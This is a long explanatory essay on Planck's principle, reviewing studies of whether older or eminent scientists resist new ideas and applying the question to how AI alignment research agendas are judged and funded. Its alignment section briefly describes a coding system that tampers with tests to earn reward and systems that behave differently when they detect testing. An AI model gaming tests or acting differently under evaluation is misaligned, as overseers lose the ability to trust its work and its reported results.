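# Expert resistance to new methods and the evaluation of AI risk research

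## What is claimed, and what would count as misjudgment

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die, not because they are persuaded. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck, who wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* (published in English in 1949) that a new truth prevails in science not by winning over the people who reject it, but when they "eventually die" and younger people who have always known it take their place. Some people now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. They hold that established researchers dismiss new methods, or warnings of new dangers, for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

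### The dispute behind the remark

In Planck's autobiography, the remark closes his account of a dispute about heat in the 1880s and 1890s. Planck argued that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one differs in kind from a weight sinking to the ground, because nothing can completely reverse the passage of heat. A rival school, the energeticists, treated the two as perfectly analogous. Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach lent that view their authority, and Planck recalled that his own sound arguments "fell on deaf ears". Readers often assume instead that he was complaining about the reception of quantum theory. CAI's *Study* (2019), a public-radio item, attributed the remark to his frustration with eminent colleagues, notably Einstein, who resisted quantum mechanics.

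Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory settled the matter, and Planck conceded that the outcome would have been the same without his own efforts. Planck describes himself as "to a certain extent even hostile" to atomism at the time, because Boltzmann made the growth of entropy (a quantity that rises whenever something irreversible happens) merely very probable, while Planck thought it had no exceptions. By 1900 he was using Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to make sense of his own radiation law, the formula for how the energy of heat radiation spreads across wavelengths. So the episode that gave rise to the principle includes an established opponent who changed his mind, Planck himself. The radiation law did not have to wait for a new generation to gain acceptance. A colleague checked it against his measurements the night Planck presented it, and two experimenters who thought they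 had found discrepancies soon withdrew their objections.

The German wording is also milder than the English. In the original, printed in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, a new truth roughly does not *usually* ("pflegt sich nicht") prevail by persuasion. Planck had hedged in the same way in a lecture to German engineers in Berlin, *Ursprung und Auswirkung wissenschaftlicher Ideen* (1933). The English version, in Planck's *The New Science*, reads "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", a reference to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle. Planck concluded from this that schools should plan their teaching well.

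O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traced "funeral by funeral" to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck, although Planck mentioned no funerals. Samuelson's 1976 textbook applied the phrase to the spread of Keynesian economics. "One funeral at a time" is a later paraphrase of the same thought.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the remark much of its scholarly weight when he quoted it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, next to a passage in which Darwin doubted that he would convince experienced naturalists and looked to the young instead. Kuhn was explaining how one paradigm, a shared framework of problems, methods and standards, replaces another. He argued that rival camps disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, so neither can prove its case to the other. He concluded that lifelong resistance is "not a violation of scientific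 standards". The stubborn scientist trusts that the old framework will eventually solve its problems, and the same trust sustains ordinary, productive research.

On the next page, Kuhn wrote that most scientists "can be reached in one way or another", and that only some, chiefly older and more experienced ones, may hold out indefinitely. As an example of what persuades the rest, he described how French opposition to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, an absurd-looking consequence that one of his opponents had drawn from the theory. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls Planck wrong and argues that scientists accept well-supported theories quickly. He cites plate tectonics, which went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. But Kuhn and Mercier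 both argue from selected cases, which cannot show how common resistance or quick acceptance is.

### Four things that "resistance" can mean

Resistance, in the broad sense, means declining to adopt, fund, publish or enter a new line of work, with or without good reason. This covers at least four different behaviours, and we can learn little about the others from evidence for one.

Planck had in mind individuals who do not change their beliefs. *Obstructions to new ideas*, a set of lecture slides, offers a mechanism in which a scientist's view of the field matures by the age of thirty or so, much as a first language does, and later ideas fall outside it. Testing this requires knowing when each scientist accepted the theory and how old they were at the time. It also requires separating conversion from replacement. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 scientists accept a theory. Ten years later, 25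 of the opponents have retired, and 25 newcomers, all believers, have taken their posts. If nobody changed their mind, 35 people now accept the theory, and Planck's principle, taken literally, predicts a figure close to that. If a survey finds 80, then 45 people switched sides, and persuasion accounts for more of the change than retirement.

A field can also stay as it is because outsiders, meaning people of any age who have not worked in it before, keep away. This can happen without anyone in the field holding a false belief. The incumbents (researchers with an established position and a record built on the current approach) might even be open to outsiders' arguments. A sign that outsiders had been keeping away would be a change in who publishes in the field after a leading figure leaves it for reasons unconnected with the science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) therefore studied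 the early deaths of eminent life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

Reviewers may also give work lower marks because it is new. Kuhn tells how Lord Rayleigh, by then an established physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association that arrived without his name by mistake. The association at first rejected it as the work of some "paradoxer", then accepted it with profuse apologies once his name was restored. The paper was the same both times, so the name must have affected the decision. To show that newness also affects decisions, an experimenter would have to hold quality fixed, vary how unfamiliar the idea is, and assign reviewers at random. Holding quality fixed is hard because new proposals may be less worked out on average, which could by itself explain lower scores.

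Finally, researchers may judge a new method accurately and still keep to the old one because doing so serves their interests. *Common sense*, an article about ethnobiological and ethnomedical research, argues that scientists who identify promising work outside their own specialty risk their status, career and funds, but it does not measure this incentive. Measuring it would require showing that researchers' choices differ from their beliefs. For example, someone could ask researchers privately which method they think is more promising, compare the answers with the grants they apply for, and check whether the gap narrows when the rewards change.

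People easily confuse these meanings. Chemistry World's *Science really does advance one funeral at a time, study suggests* reported, based on research into scientists' deaths, that Planck had turned out to be right. But that research counted publications and grants, and papers by newcomers could surge even if every incumbent had an open mind. The remedies also differ, because a funder that makes its scoring fairer to unusual proposals does nothing for people who never apply.

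### When resistance is misjudgment

None of this behaviour is automatically a mistake. A misjudgment is an estimate of a method's promise that was wrong given the evidence available at the time, not just one that turned out badly. The usual example is Copernicus. Sixteenth-century scholars mostly did not believe his claim that the earth moves, and although he was right, they had decent grounds for doubt. Mercier points out that the heliocentric model accounted for the data hardly better than its rivals, relied on inelegant fixes and could not explain why nobody feels the motion. Kuhn likewise says it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

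Planck's own quarrel is harder to grade. He believed he had a conclusive proof, and about heat and falling weights he was right. Yet the law he was defending had no exceptions, and the law that physicists ended up with is statistical. A colleague who doubted him in 1890 was doubting something partly right and partly wrong. (The energeticists, as it happens, picked the part that was right.)

Refusals are also hard to score because they seldom come with an estimate of the method's chances. If a grant officer gives a method a one-in-ten chance and turns it down, its later success alone doesn't show that the officer misjudged it. The error would show up over many decisions, if half the methods rated at one in ten went on to work. A refusal also doesn't always imply a low estimate, since the work may cost too much or another group may be better placed to do it. People can also misjudge by taking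 up a new approach too readily. Kuhn remarks that scientists who desert a tradition on aesthetic grounds alone often "turn out to have been misled", and a tally of refusals would miss them.

Kuhn raises the problem that if rival camps apply different standards, it is not obvious who can call an estimate wrong. He accepted that a historian can find people who were unreasonable to resist for as long as they did, such as Joseph Priestley, who never accepted the oxygen theory. But he denied that resistance becomes unscientific at any point. His position probably still allows us to judge an estimate wrong if both camps would recognise the question, such as whether a method will reach a stated accuracy by a stated date, though few disputes in the history of science took that form.

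### Why lists of rejected ideas prove little

Popular accounts rely on a different kind of evidence, lists of great ideas that experts once scorned. Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas* begins with Boltzmann's atoms and attributes such rejections mainly to bias. But these lists include only ideas that later succeeded. People retell the stories of false rejections, where experts turn down a method that would have succeeded, and forget the ideas that were rightly rejected. A list of twenty vindicated ideas could mean that experts rejected forty ideas and were wrong about half of them, or that they rejected twenty thousand and were wrong about one in a thousand. To tell these cases apart, we need to count the failures too, and we need some idea of the base rate, the share of all proposed new methods that eventually succeed.

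Journals keep records of what they reject, so peer review gives a partial view of the missing cases. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 articles that one journal rejected, 243 of which were eventually published in other journals. The remaining 88 left no citations to count. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tracked rejected manuscripts from many journals and found that they received, on average, about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Reviewers' opinions are informative even among rejected papers. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals in which rejected papers with better reviewer scores later received more citations.

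Editors and reviewers can judge papers well on average and still miss exceptional ones. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) summarises a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues of three elite medical journals, where editors and reviewers generally chose well but rejected many articles that became highly cited. The summary also warns that strategies which raise the average quality of published work may increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

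Citations measure attention, and a paper in a less visible journal gets less of it. Lists of vindicated ideas make experts look worse than they are. Untried projects have the opposite effect, because when a refusal ends a project before anyone tries it, no later success can show that the refusal was a mistake. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Alignment and research agendas

These problems are acute in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's output scores well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. If they reward a coding system whenever its program passes a set of tests, training may produce a system that writes good programs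 or one that tampers with the tests, because both earn the full reward. Human raters can catch some of this, until the work becomes too long or too difficult for them to check.

A research agenda is a programme of linked problems and methods that a group proposes to work on for years. Interpretability is one agenda in alignment. Its researchers try to work out what a network is computing internally, partly in the hope of detecting a dangerous aim before it shows in behaviour. They have to find the right units to study and establish what those units represent, then do both for a system of commercial size. Researchers in AI control assume that a system may be untrustworthy, and design monitoring and restrictions to keep it from doing serious damage even if it is. Others work on mathematical theories of goal-directed agents. A single experiment rarely refutes an agenda. People back one for what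 they expect it to produce, much as scientists in Kuhn's account choose between paradigms based "less on past achievement than on future promise".

Expert opinion affects AI risk research in two ways. Established AI researchers' views on whether advanced AI is dangerous at all influence how much alignment research gets funded. Within alignment, a much smaller group decides which research agendas get people and money.

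The field is young, and few research agendas have run long enough to be evaluated, so there is little record against which to check anyone's judgment. An established alignment researcher may well be under forty, so old age is unlikely to explain their attachment to an approach.

Success is hard to observe, too. The failures that worry researchers most would come from systems more capable than today's, and a method that works now may not work on those. Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous, because a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Kuhn noted that while a field has competing schools and no shared paradigm, progress is very hard to see except from inside each school. An alignment agenda can advance steadily by its own measures while outsiders doubt that the measures bear on the problem. Kuhn also thought natural scientists move fast partly because they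 can pick problems they have good reason to believe they can solve, a freedom that engineers and many doctors lack. Like engineers, alignment researchers take on their problem because it looks urgent, whether or not the tools to solve it exist.

A small number of AI companies, philanthropic funders and government institutes pay for most AI risk research, so few people choose what gets funded. Papers rejected by that medical journal appeared in 84 others, but a group whose agenda fails to interest the main alignment funders has far fewer other places to apply. If the funders rely on the same advisers, a single misjudgment can end a line of work that would have continued in a larger field.

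## Do older scientists accept new ideas more slowly?

Researchers have tested Planck's principle directly on a few famous changes of theory, usually dating each scientist's acceptance from the scientist's own publications. In these cases, age mattered less than Planck suggested, and the earliest converts were sometimes older than their colleagues. More recent studies of citation records covering millions of careers find that scientists' work changes as they get older. However, what people write and cite is only indirect evidence of what they are willing to accept.

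### Four changes of theory

In *Planck's Principle*, an early test published in 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond traced when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. The few who held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among the great majority who accepted it within the decade, older scientists were no slower than younger ones. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, gives the sample as 78 scientists and reports that age had no influence on acceptance, which is fair for the majority but leaves out the holdouts.

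Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, asked the same question about cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history. He classified 117 scholars as cliometricians or non-cliometricians and checked how well their year of birth predicted the label. Birth year was a statistically significant predictor but explained less than 10% of the variation.

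That is small, but not quite negligible. Suppose 66% of the younger half of scholars accept a method and 34% of the older half do. Age group then explains about 10% of the variation in acceptance. So Diamond's result rules out a clean split between generations, but older scholars could still be noticeably less likely to accept the method. The label also mixes belief with training, since a historian who never learned statistics might think cliometrics sound and still not practise it.

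Diamond had tried a similar test on marginal utility theory, which transformed economics after 1871. He distrusted the result, partly because everyone on his list of people who accepted the theory had been between 4 and 34 in 1871, so he had no old economists to compare them with.

Gilman McCann studied chemistry papers from 1760 to 1795, when Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of burning displaced the phlogiston theory. Over the whole period, younger authors used the oxygen theory more. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists used the theory more than older ones only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers. McCann also argued that the average age of British scientists was rising while that of French scientists fell, and that this slowed acceptance in Britain among scientists of every age.

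Peter Messeri found an even stronger reversal in his 1988 study of plate tectonics. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to judge when each began to work on the assumption that the continents move. Those who had done so by 1963 were, on average, nineteen years further into their careers than those who hadn't. In 1964 the gap was twenty-three years. There were few early adopters, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the direction is the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts. The gap narrowed and then reversed after studies of the sea floor and seismology produced strong evidence in 1966 and 1967.

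Messeri argued that supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and that established scientists are better able to take that risk. Once the theory becomes respectable, the risk falls and younger scientists adopt it faster than older ones. This explanation also fits McCann's chemists, and it means that the apparent effect of age depends on when you look. The early converts may be older than other scientists, while the last holdouts, who are the ones people remember, are mostly old.

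Like the popular lists of scorned ideas, all four studies cover only ideas that were eventually accepted. If young scientists are simply readier to adopt anything new, these studies will include their early acceptance of oxygen and plate tectonics but leave out the wrong ideas they adopted. Messeri's study also starts in the 1960s, decades after geologists harshly criticized and rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, so it can't show whether age played a part in that rejection.

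### New ideas in biomedical papers

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, used a much larger sample of 20 million biomedical articles. According to BioEd Online, their program identified every string of one to three words in each title and abstract, recorded when it first appeared in the literature, and counted its later appearances. The most popular was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA, which appeared in more than 176,000 papers. The researchers then looked at who had used the most successful terms early.

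Younger scientists tried out newer ideas considerably more often than older ones, except for the very newest scientists. The papers most likely to try out newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior scientists mainly obstruct new ideas. The method has the same weakness as the historical studies. It counts only terms that later became popular, so a scientist who took up ten fads and one real advance would look like a good judge of new ideas.

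The age of the person proposing an idea also matters. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, another study of biomedicine, found that researchers close to an innovator in the scientific network adopted young innovators' ideas most, while more distant researchers favored the ideas of mid-career innovators. A young scientist's idea may therefore spread slowly partly because of who knows its author, and not because older colleagues considered and rejected it.

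### How scientists' work changes over a career

In May 2026, Cui, Lin and colleagues published *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* in the journal *Science*. They followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, according to Steimer's (2026) University of Chicago summary, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. They measured age as years since a scientist's first publication, so someone who first published at forty still counts as young at forty-five.

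As scientists' careers progressed, their work became better at linking ideas that nobody had previously connected (novelty), but less likely to replace old ideas with new ones (disruption). The works they cited also got older, by about one month for each year of their careers, which the researchers call the "nostalgia effect".

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, reports that the average age of a cited work was eight years for beginners and twelve years for scientists four decades into their careers. This increase is small, at about one month per year. If a scientist kept citing the same papers, their average age would rise by twelve months every year.

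The finding about disruption is more striking, and it depends entirely on how the researchers measured it. The disruption index looks at later papers and sorts them by what they cite. Let i be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, j the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k the number that cite the references but not the paper. Then:

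D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The index is based on the idea that if a paper overturns earlier work, later researchers will stop citing that work. Suppose a paper describes a new laboratory technique and cites ten earlier papers. Six later papers cite it but none of the ten, two cite it along with some of the ten, and twelve cite some of the ten but not the new paper. Its score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. The score would be 1, the maximum, if all the later papers cited the new paper and none of its sources, and −1, the minimum, if they all cited both.

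Cui and colleagues studied scientists with careers of at least forty years and found that their chance of producing a paper in the top 10% for disruption fell sharply as their careers went on, in every field examined. A separate 2025 study, *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers*, also found that scientists' most disruptive period comes earlier than it would if their papers appeared in random order.

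### Does the index measure innovation?

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that these results show only changes in citation habits. They point out that a paper cited just three times can score well without being a scientific revolution. If two later papers cite it without its references and one cites it with them, its score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, which is higher than that of the laboratory technique above.

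Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed Cui and colleagues' comparison of countries, in which places with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tended to produce more disruptive work. The published chart left the highest-scoring countries unlabelled. When Larrègue and Gingras added the names, Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero on the disruption index, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India was 26th and China 66th, at 26.9%, even though China's scientists had about the same average career age as Iraq's and Nigeria's. Most of the top ten countries had small research systems. One possible reason for their high scores is that researchers there cite a local paper instead of the international literature it drew on, which the index counts as disruption.

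The ranking seriously weakens the comparison between countries, but it weakens the finding about careers less. The country chart counts any paper that scores above zero, however slightly, whereas the career analysis is based on the top 10%. Citation habits may also differ more between Iraq and the United States than between a physicist at 30 and the same physicist at 60. Still, papers with very few citations can easily get extreme scores, so the higher threshold doesn't solve the problem.

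Missing data can distort the index too. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so j and k are both zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. This matters for studies of ageing because, if older records are more often incomplete, scientists' early papers will look more disruptive than they were. In August 2026 *Nature* published a dispute over whether such records explain a reported long-term decline in disruption across science. INSEAD reports that the original researchers reran the analysis with their critics' data and model and still found a large decline.

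Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, found that the fall in disruption scores over individual careers remained after they adjusted for calendar time. The decline in the score is therefore probably real, but this doesn't establish what the score means.

James Evans, who co-wrote the May paper, has helped produce some of the best evidence on that. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) separated two kinds of paper that the disruption index tends to group together. Foundational papers start a line of research, and later authors cite them alongside the work that followed. Generalizing papers supply something that people in many fields can use, and later authors cite them in isolation. The paper that introduced CRISPR gene editing and a paper about ImageJ, a popular program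 for analysing images, both score very high on disruption, but the first is strongly foundational and the second strongly generalizing.

About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive were of the generalizing kind. Fang and Evans found that scientists further into their careers produced much less generalizing work but slightly more foundational work. They report only associations, and the link with foundational work was weak. But if they are right, a large part of what declines with age is the production of widely useful tools, methods and reviews, which is very different from the resistance to new ideas that Planck complained about.

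Deng and colleagues reached a compatible result when they studied lasting disruption, meaning papers that displaced earlier work and were not soon displaced themselves. Among 206,130 scientists with careers of more than forty years, the probability that a paper met both conditions rose from roughly 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% in its fortieth year. In computer science and mathematics, the probability fell over the career. At the same level of disruption, papers by senior scientists attracted more citations, media attention and grants. Reputation may therefore help their work to last, so the overall rise doesn't prove that older scientists choose better problems.

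### The end of compulsory retirement

Cui and colleagues also tried to show that keeping older scientists in their posts changes what scientists across a country cite. Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. They compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after this changed, and concluded that the change caused American scientists to cite older literature.

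Larrègue and Gingras show that the evidence is weak. The difference was statistically significant in only two years, 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about three months in the average age of a reference. When they looked at a longer period, they found that references had been getting steadily older in both countries, with no visible jump after 1994. In the data that Cui and colleagues used, the gap between the two countries began to open around 1989, five years before the rule ended, so the data are poor evidence that ending the rule caused it. In another database the gap almost disappears, with average reference ages of 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2024.

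### Researchers who change fields

If scientists' work does become less disruptive with age, the decline varies between scientists. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the May paper, compares scientists who keep entering new fields with those who stay put. In its formula, the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as their number of papers raised to the power β. A higher β means that the scientist keeps branching out. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers raised his count of fields by about 65%. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a β of 0.23, the increase was about 17%.

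The researchers then divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years into four groups by β. Disruption declined with age in all four, but the quarter who moved around most were more disruptive at every stage. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as the least mobile quarter were at the beginning of theirs. However, they published considerably fewer papers a year.

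Changing fields may keep scientists inventive, or inventive people may be more likely to get restless and move. The index may also overstate how disruptive their work is. A physicist who moves into biology will probably cite some physics, and biologists who use the resulting paper have little reason to cite that physics too, so even a modest paper may score as disruptive. Mobile scientists were also less attached to the literature they had read in training, a finding that doesn't depend on the index. Their most-cited reference tended to come from later in their careers. Cui and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that scientists who took up new topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work than those who didn't.

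### Producing less disruptive work and judging badly

Evans has drawn a much stronger conclusion, similar to Planck's, telling Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". But a scientist who has stopped writing disruptive papers can still be an excellent judge of other people's. Senior researchers spend more time on administration, leadership and reviewing, which leaves less for keeping up with the literature. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming good at one method may also sensibly keep using it while encouraging students to try another.

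The evidence for "fighting" comes mainly from critical citations. In the 2022 version, the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career, and scientists were more likely to direct such citations at people younger than themselves. However, the researchers used a computer model to sort the citations and counted every one it labelled "contrast or compare" as critical. A citation could get that label because a paper reported that a new method gave different results from an older one, even if the paper didn't object to anything. For the later research, Cui and colleagues had people label 20,000 passages according to whether they challenged or questioned the cited work or expressed a different viewpoint. This is a better measure of disagreement, though it doesn't show who was right.

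The Jerusalem Post reports that they also compared preprints with the published journal versions and found that the references shifted towards older work after peer review. Reviewers may have pushed their own favourites or noticed that the authors had missed something important, and we can't tell which from the age of the added references alone.

None of these studies tests whether scientists' judgment gets worse with age. A test would have to collect criticisms that older and younger scientists made of new work at the time, including work that deserved the criticism, and check how many held up. Even famous cases are hard to score. Cui and colleagues open their 2022 paper with Einstein, who spent his later years attacking quantum mechanics. He was wrong about the theory, but some of the paradoxes he devised to discredit it described effects that physicists later observed, and his objections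 ended up strengthening the theory.

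## What happens to a field after a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how a leading scientist's presence affects everyone else's work, which comparing older scientists with younger ones doesn't show. They looked at areas of biomedical research before and after an eminent scientist died, and found that outsiders published more after the death. Some journalists took this as a vindication of Planck.

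According to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the project followed an earlier one in which Azoulay and Graff Zivin studied the co-authors of star scientists who had died. They expected the co-authors to compete for the vacant position or choose a successor. Instead, everyone who had written with the star published less afterward, and their work was less important. The earlier project did not show whether the star's area of research also shrank, or whether people who had never worked with the star moved in.

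### How the study worked

The researchers identified 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, using criteria such as large grants, heavy citation, patents and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61.

Next, the researchers had to define each star's field. They used PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, because grouping papers by citations or collaborations would have built in the relationships they wanted to study. PubMed's software rates the similarity of two papers from the words in their titles and abstracts and from keywords that the library's indexers assign. For each paper on which the star was last author (normally the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, the papers that PubMed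 rated as similar to it made up one subfield.

The yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. For one of them, a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, PubMed returned 72 related articles, some by people he may never have met. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in all. The median subfield had only 58 papers when the star died, so it is closer to a single research question than to a discipline such as genetics.

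Research topics rise and fall even when no star scientist dies, so a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading. For each starting paper, the researchers looked for others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C from the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The researchers built subfields around the matched papers in the same way, which gave them 31,142 controls.

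The researchers then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose outsiders publish 4 papers a year in a subfield before its star dies and 3.3 a year afterwards, while in the matched subfields the number falls from 4 to 3. The subfield that lost its star then has 10% more outsider papers than we would expect from the matched subfields. This is evidence that the death had an effect only if the two groups would have changed alike without it. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups did follow similar paths up to the death.

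The regression applies the same idea to all the subfields at once:

E[y] = exp(β₀ + β₁ · After + β₂ · After × Treated + f(age) + δ + γ)

y is the number of papers in one subfield in one year. "After" is 0 through the year the star dies and 1 afterwards, and control subfields use the death date of the subfield they are matched to. "Treated" is 1 only for subfields that lost a star. The last three terms control for the subfield's age, the calendar year and any permanent feature of the subfield, such as a need for costly equipment. So β₁ measures the change common to both groups around the date of death, and β₂ measures the additional change in subfields that lost a star. Because these terms are inside an exponential, a β₂ of 0.082 means the number of papers was e^0.082 times what it would otherwise have been, or about 8.6% higher.

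### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from others

The researchers left out the star's own papers, so losing those can't explain any of the changes. They counted a paper as a collaborator's if they could identify at least one author who had ever written with the star. Relative to the controls, collaborators' papers fell by 20.7% after the death, and everyone else's rose by 8.6%. (Older accounts differ, as a 2016 summary of a draft by Azoulay and colleagues gave a fall of about 40%.) Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so total output rose by about 5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed much the same pattern.

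The 8.6% increase in papers by non-collaborators is an average difference over the whole period after the scientist's death, although Undark reported it as annual growth. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so the increase is roughly one extra paper every three or four years.

In the raw data, output fell after the death in both groups, but more slowly in the subfields that had lost a star. The decline is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers built each subfield around a paper from the star's last five years, so its output tends to peak at about that time. A headline like Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds* is therefore misleading about what happened in a typical subfield.

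Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin ranked each paper by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year. The number of papers in the top 1% rose by about 38% (a coefficient of 0.320), while the number in the lower ranks barely changed. In their online appendix, they also separated the 229 stars who died after a long illness from the 185 who died suddenly. The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages.

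| Non-collaborators' papers, by citation rank | All deaths | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +9% | +14% | +3% |
| Bottom quarter | −3% | +4% | −10% |
| Second quarter | +1% | +9% | −7% |
| Third quarter | +3% | +10% | −4% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% | +16% | +9% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% | +24% | +28% |
| Top 1% | +38% | +40% | +36% |

Sudden deaths are the better test, because a star who is ill for years can arrange a succession. After sudden deaths, the overall increase was only about 3%, which could easily be chance, but highly cited papers increased about as much as they did after expected deaths. This makes the result for highly cited papers more secure than the better-known 8.6%. But such papers are rare, and the average subfield had only about 1.3 papers in the top 1% by the time its star died.

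The overall figure also depends on choices in the analysis. When the researchers pooled each star's subfields into one, non-collaborators' papers increased by 28%. When they used one control for each subfield instead of about ten, the increase was 5%, which could be due to chance. In case the stress of competing with rivals had contributed to some of the deaths, they also excluded stars who died of heart attacks. The increase became slightly larger.

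### Outsiders with newer ideas

The researchers measured how much of each author's previous work lay in the star's subfields. After the star's death, papers by authors with no previous work there rose by about 12%, and papers by those with a little rose by about 10%. Papers by the authors who had been most active there, the competitors one might expect to take over, did not increase.

These newcomers were outsiders in the sense used earlier, but they were not Planck's "new generation". Nearly all had published elsewhere, and in a 2015 draft Azoulay and colleagues reported that they were not necessarily younger on average. Some later became prominent scientists. The number of papers by people who later joined the national academies or became Howard Hughes investigators (a prestigious research appointment) rose by 23%, compared with 7% for authors who never did.

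The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions. The number of papers most similar to the star's own rose by about 12%, while the number of more distant ones did not rise. But the newcomers drew on different sources. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, and those that cited some of its earlier work did not increase. The growth was also in papers with recent references, not older ones. Papers that did not cite the star's work grew by 16%, but those that did still grew by 8%, so the newcomers had not discarded the star's work altogether.

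The newcomers did not overturn much either. The increase came from papers with middling scores on a simpler version of the disruption index, (i − j) / (i + j), which leaves out later papers that cite only the earlier work. The most disruptive 5% of papers showed no increase. The index is a doubtful measure, but Azoulay is cautious for his own reasons. He told Undark that "we don't really know whether they are coming in and turning against the superstar". He thinks the changes were probably closer to what Kuhn called normal science, in which a consensus shifts gradually, than to the replacement of one theory by another.

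### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few stars were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that evaluate grant applications, and only three edited journals. Leaving these scientists out hardly changed the results, so such control can't explain the increase. Stars may still have influenced decisions as ordinary referees of papers, but the researchers had no data on that.

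Azoulay and colleagues instead favour the explanation that outsiders are reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist even if that person does nothing to stop them. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman told Undark that scientists have more ideas than time, and may ask whether a controversial idea would take too much energy to gain traction. If this explanation is right, more outsiders should enter a field when the star who died was more eminent.

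Non-collaborators' papers increased more after the deaths of more eminent stars, on all four measures of eminence that the researchers tried. When they divided stars by total citations, the increase was 13% for the more cited half and 4% for the rest. For grant funding, the figures were 18% and 1%. But judging by the standard errors, only the gap for funding is clearly larger than chance would produce. And for members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, whom the researchers call "the elite within the elite", the increase was about 3% and could have been due to chance.

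The explanation also changed between the 2015 draft and the published version. In the draft, Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the star's citations or publications, and they attributed the effect to collaborators who held positions of power. The estimated increase in non-collaborators' papers was about 8% in both versions. The published results fit the idea that a star's eminence deters outsiders better than the idea that stars block them directly, but the evidence for deterrence is weaker than the evidence for the increase itself.

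The published study still describes collaborators as gatekeepers after the star's death. After the deaths of the more cited stars, non-collaborators published 14% more papers in subfields where no collaborator had recently sat on an NIH panel, but their output didn't rise where at least one had. The increase was also smaller where collaborators held more of the subfield's grants, and where the subfield's researchers mostly wrote papers with one another.

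This evidence is only suggestive. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and subfields with well-placed collaborators probably differ from others in other ways too. Among the less cited stars, the result for grant panels was reversed, with an increase of about 16% where collaborators had sat on them and none where they hadn't. Another possible explanation, as Undark points out, is that journal editors accepted more papers from other people because they were receiving fewer from the star's group. The researchers never asked the newcomers why they had come, or whether they knew the star had died.

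### What the popular version leaves out

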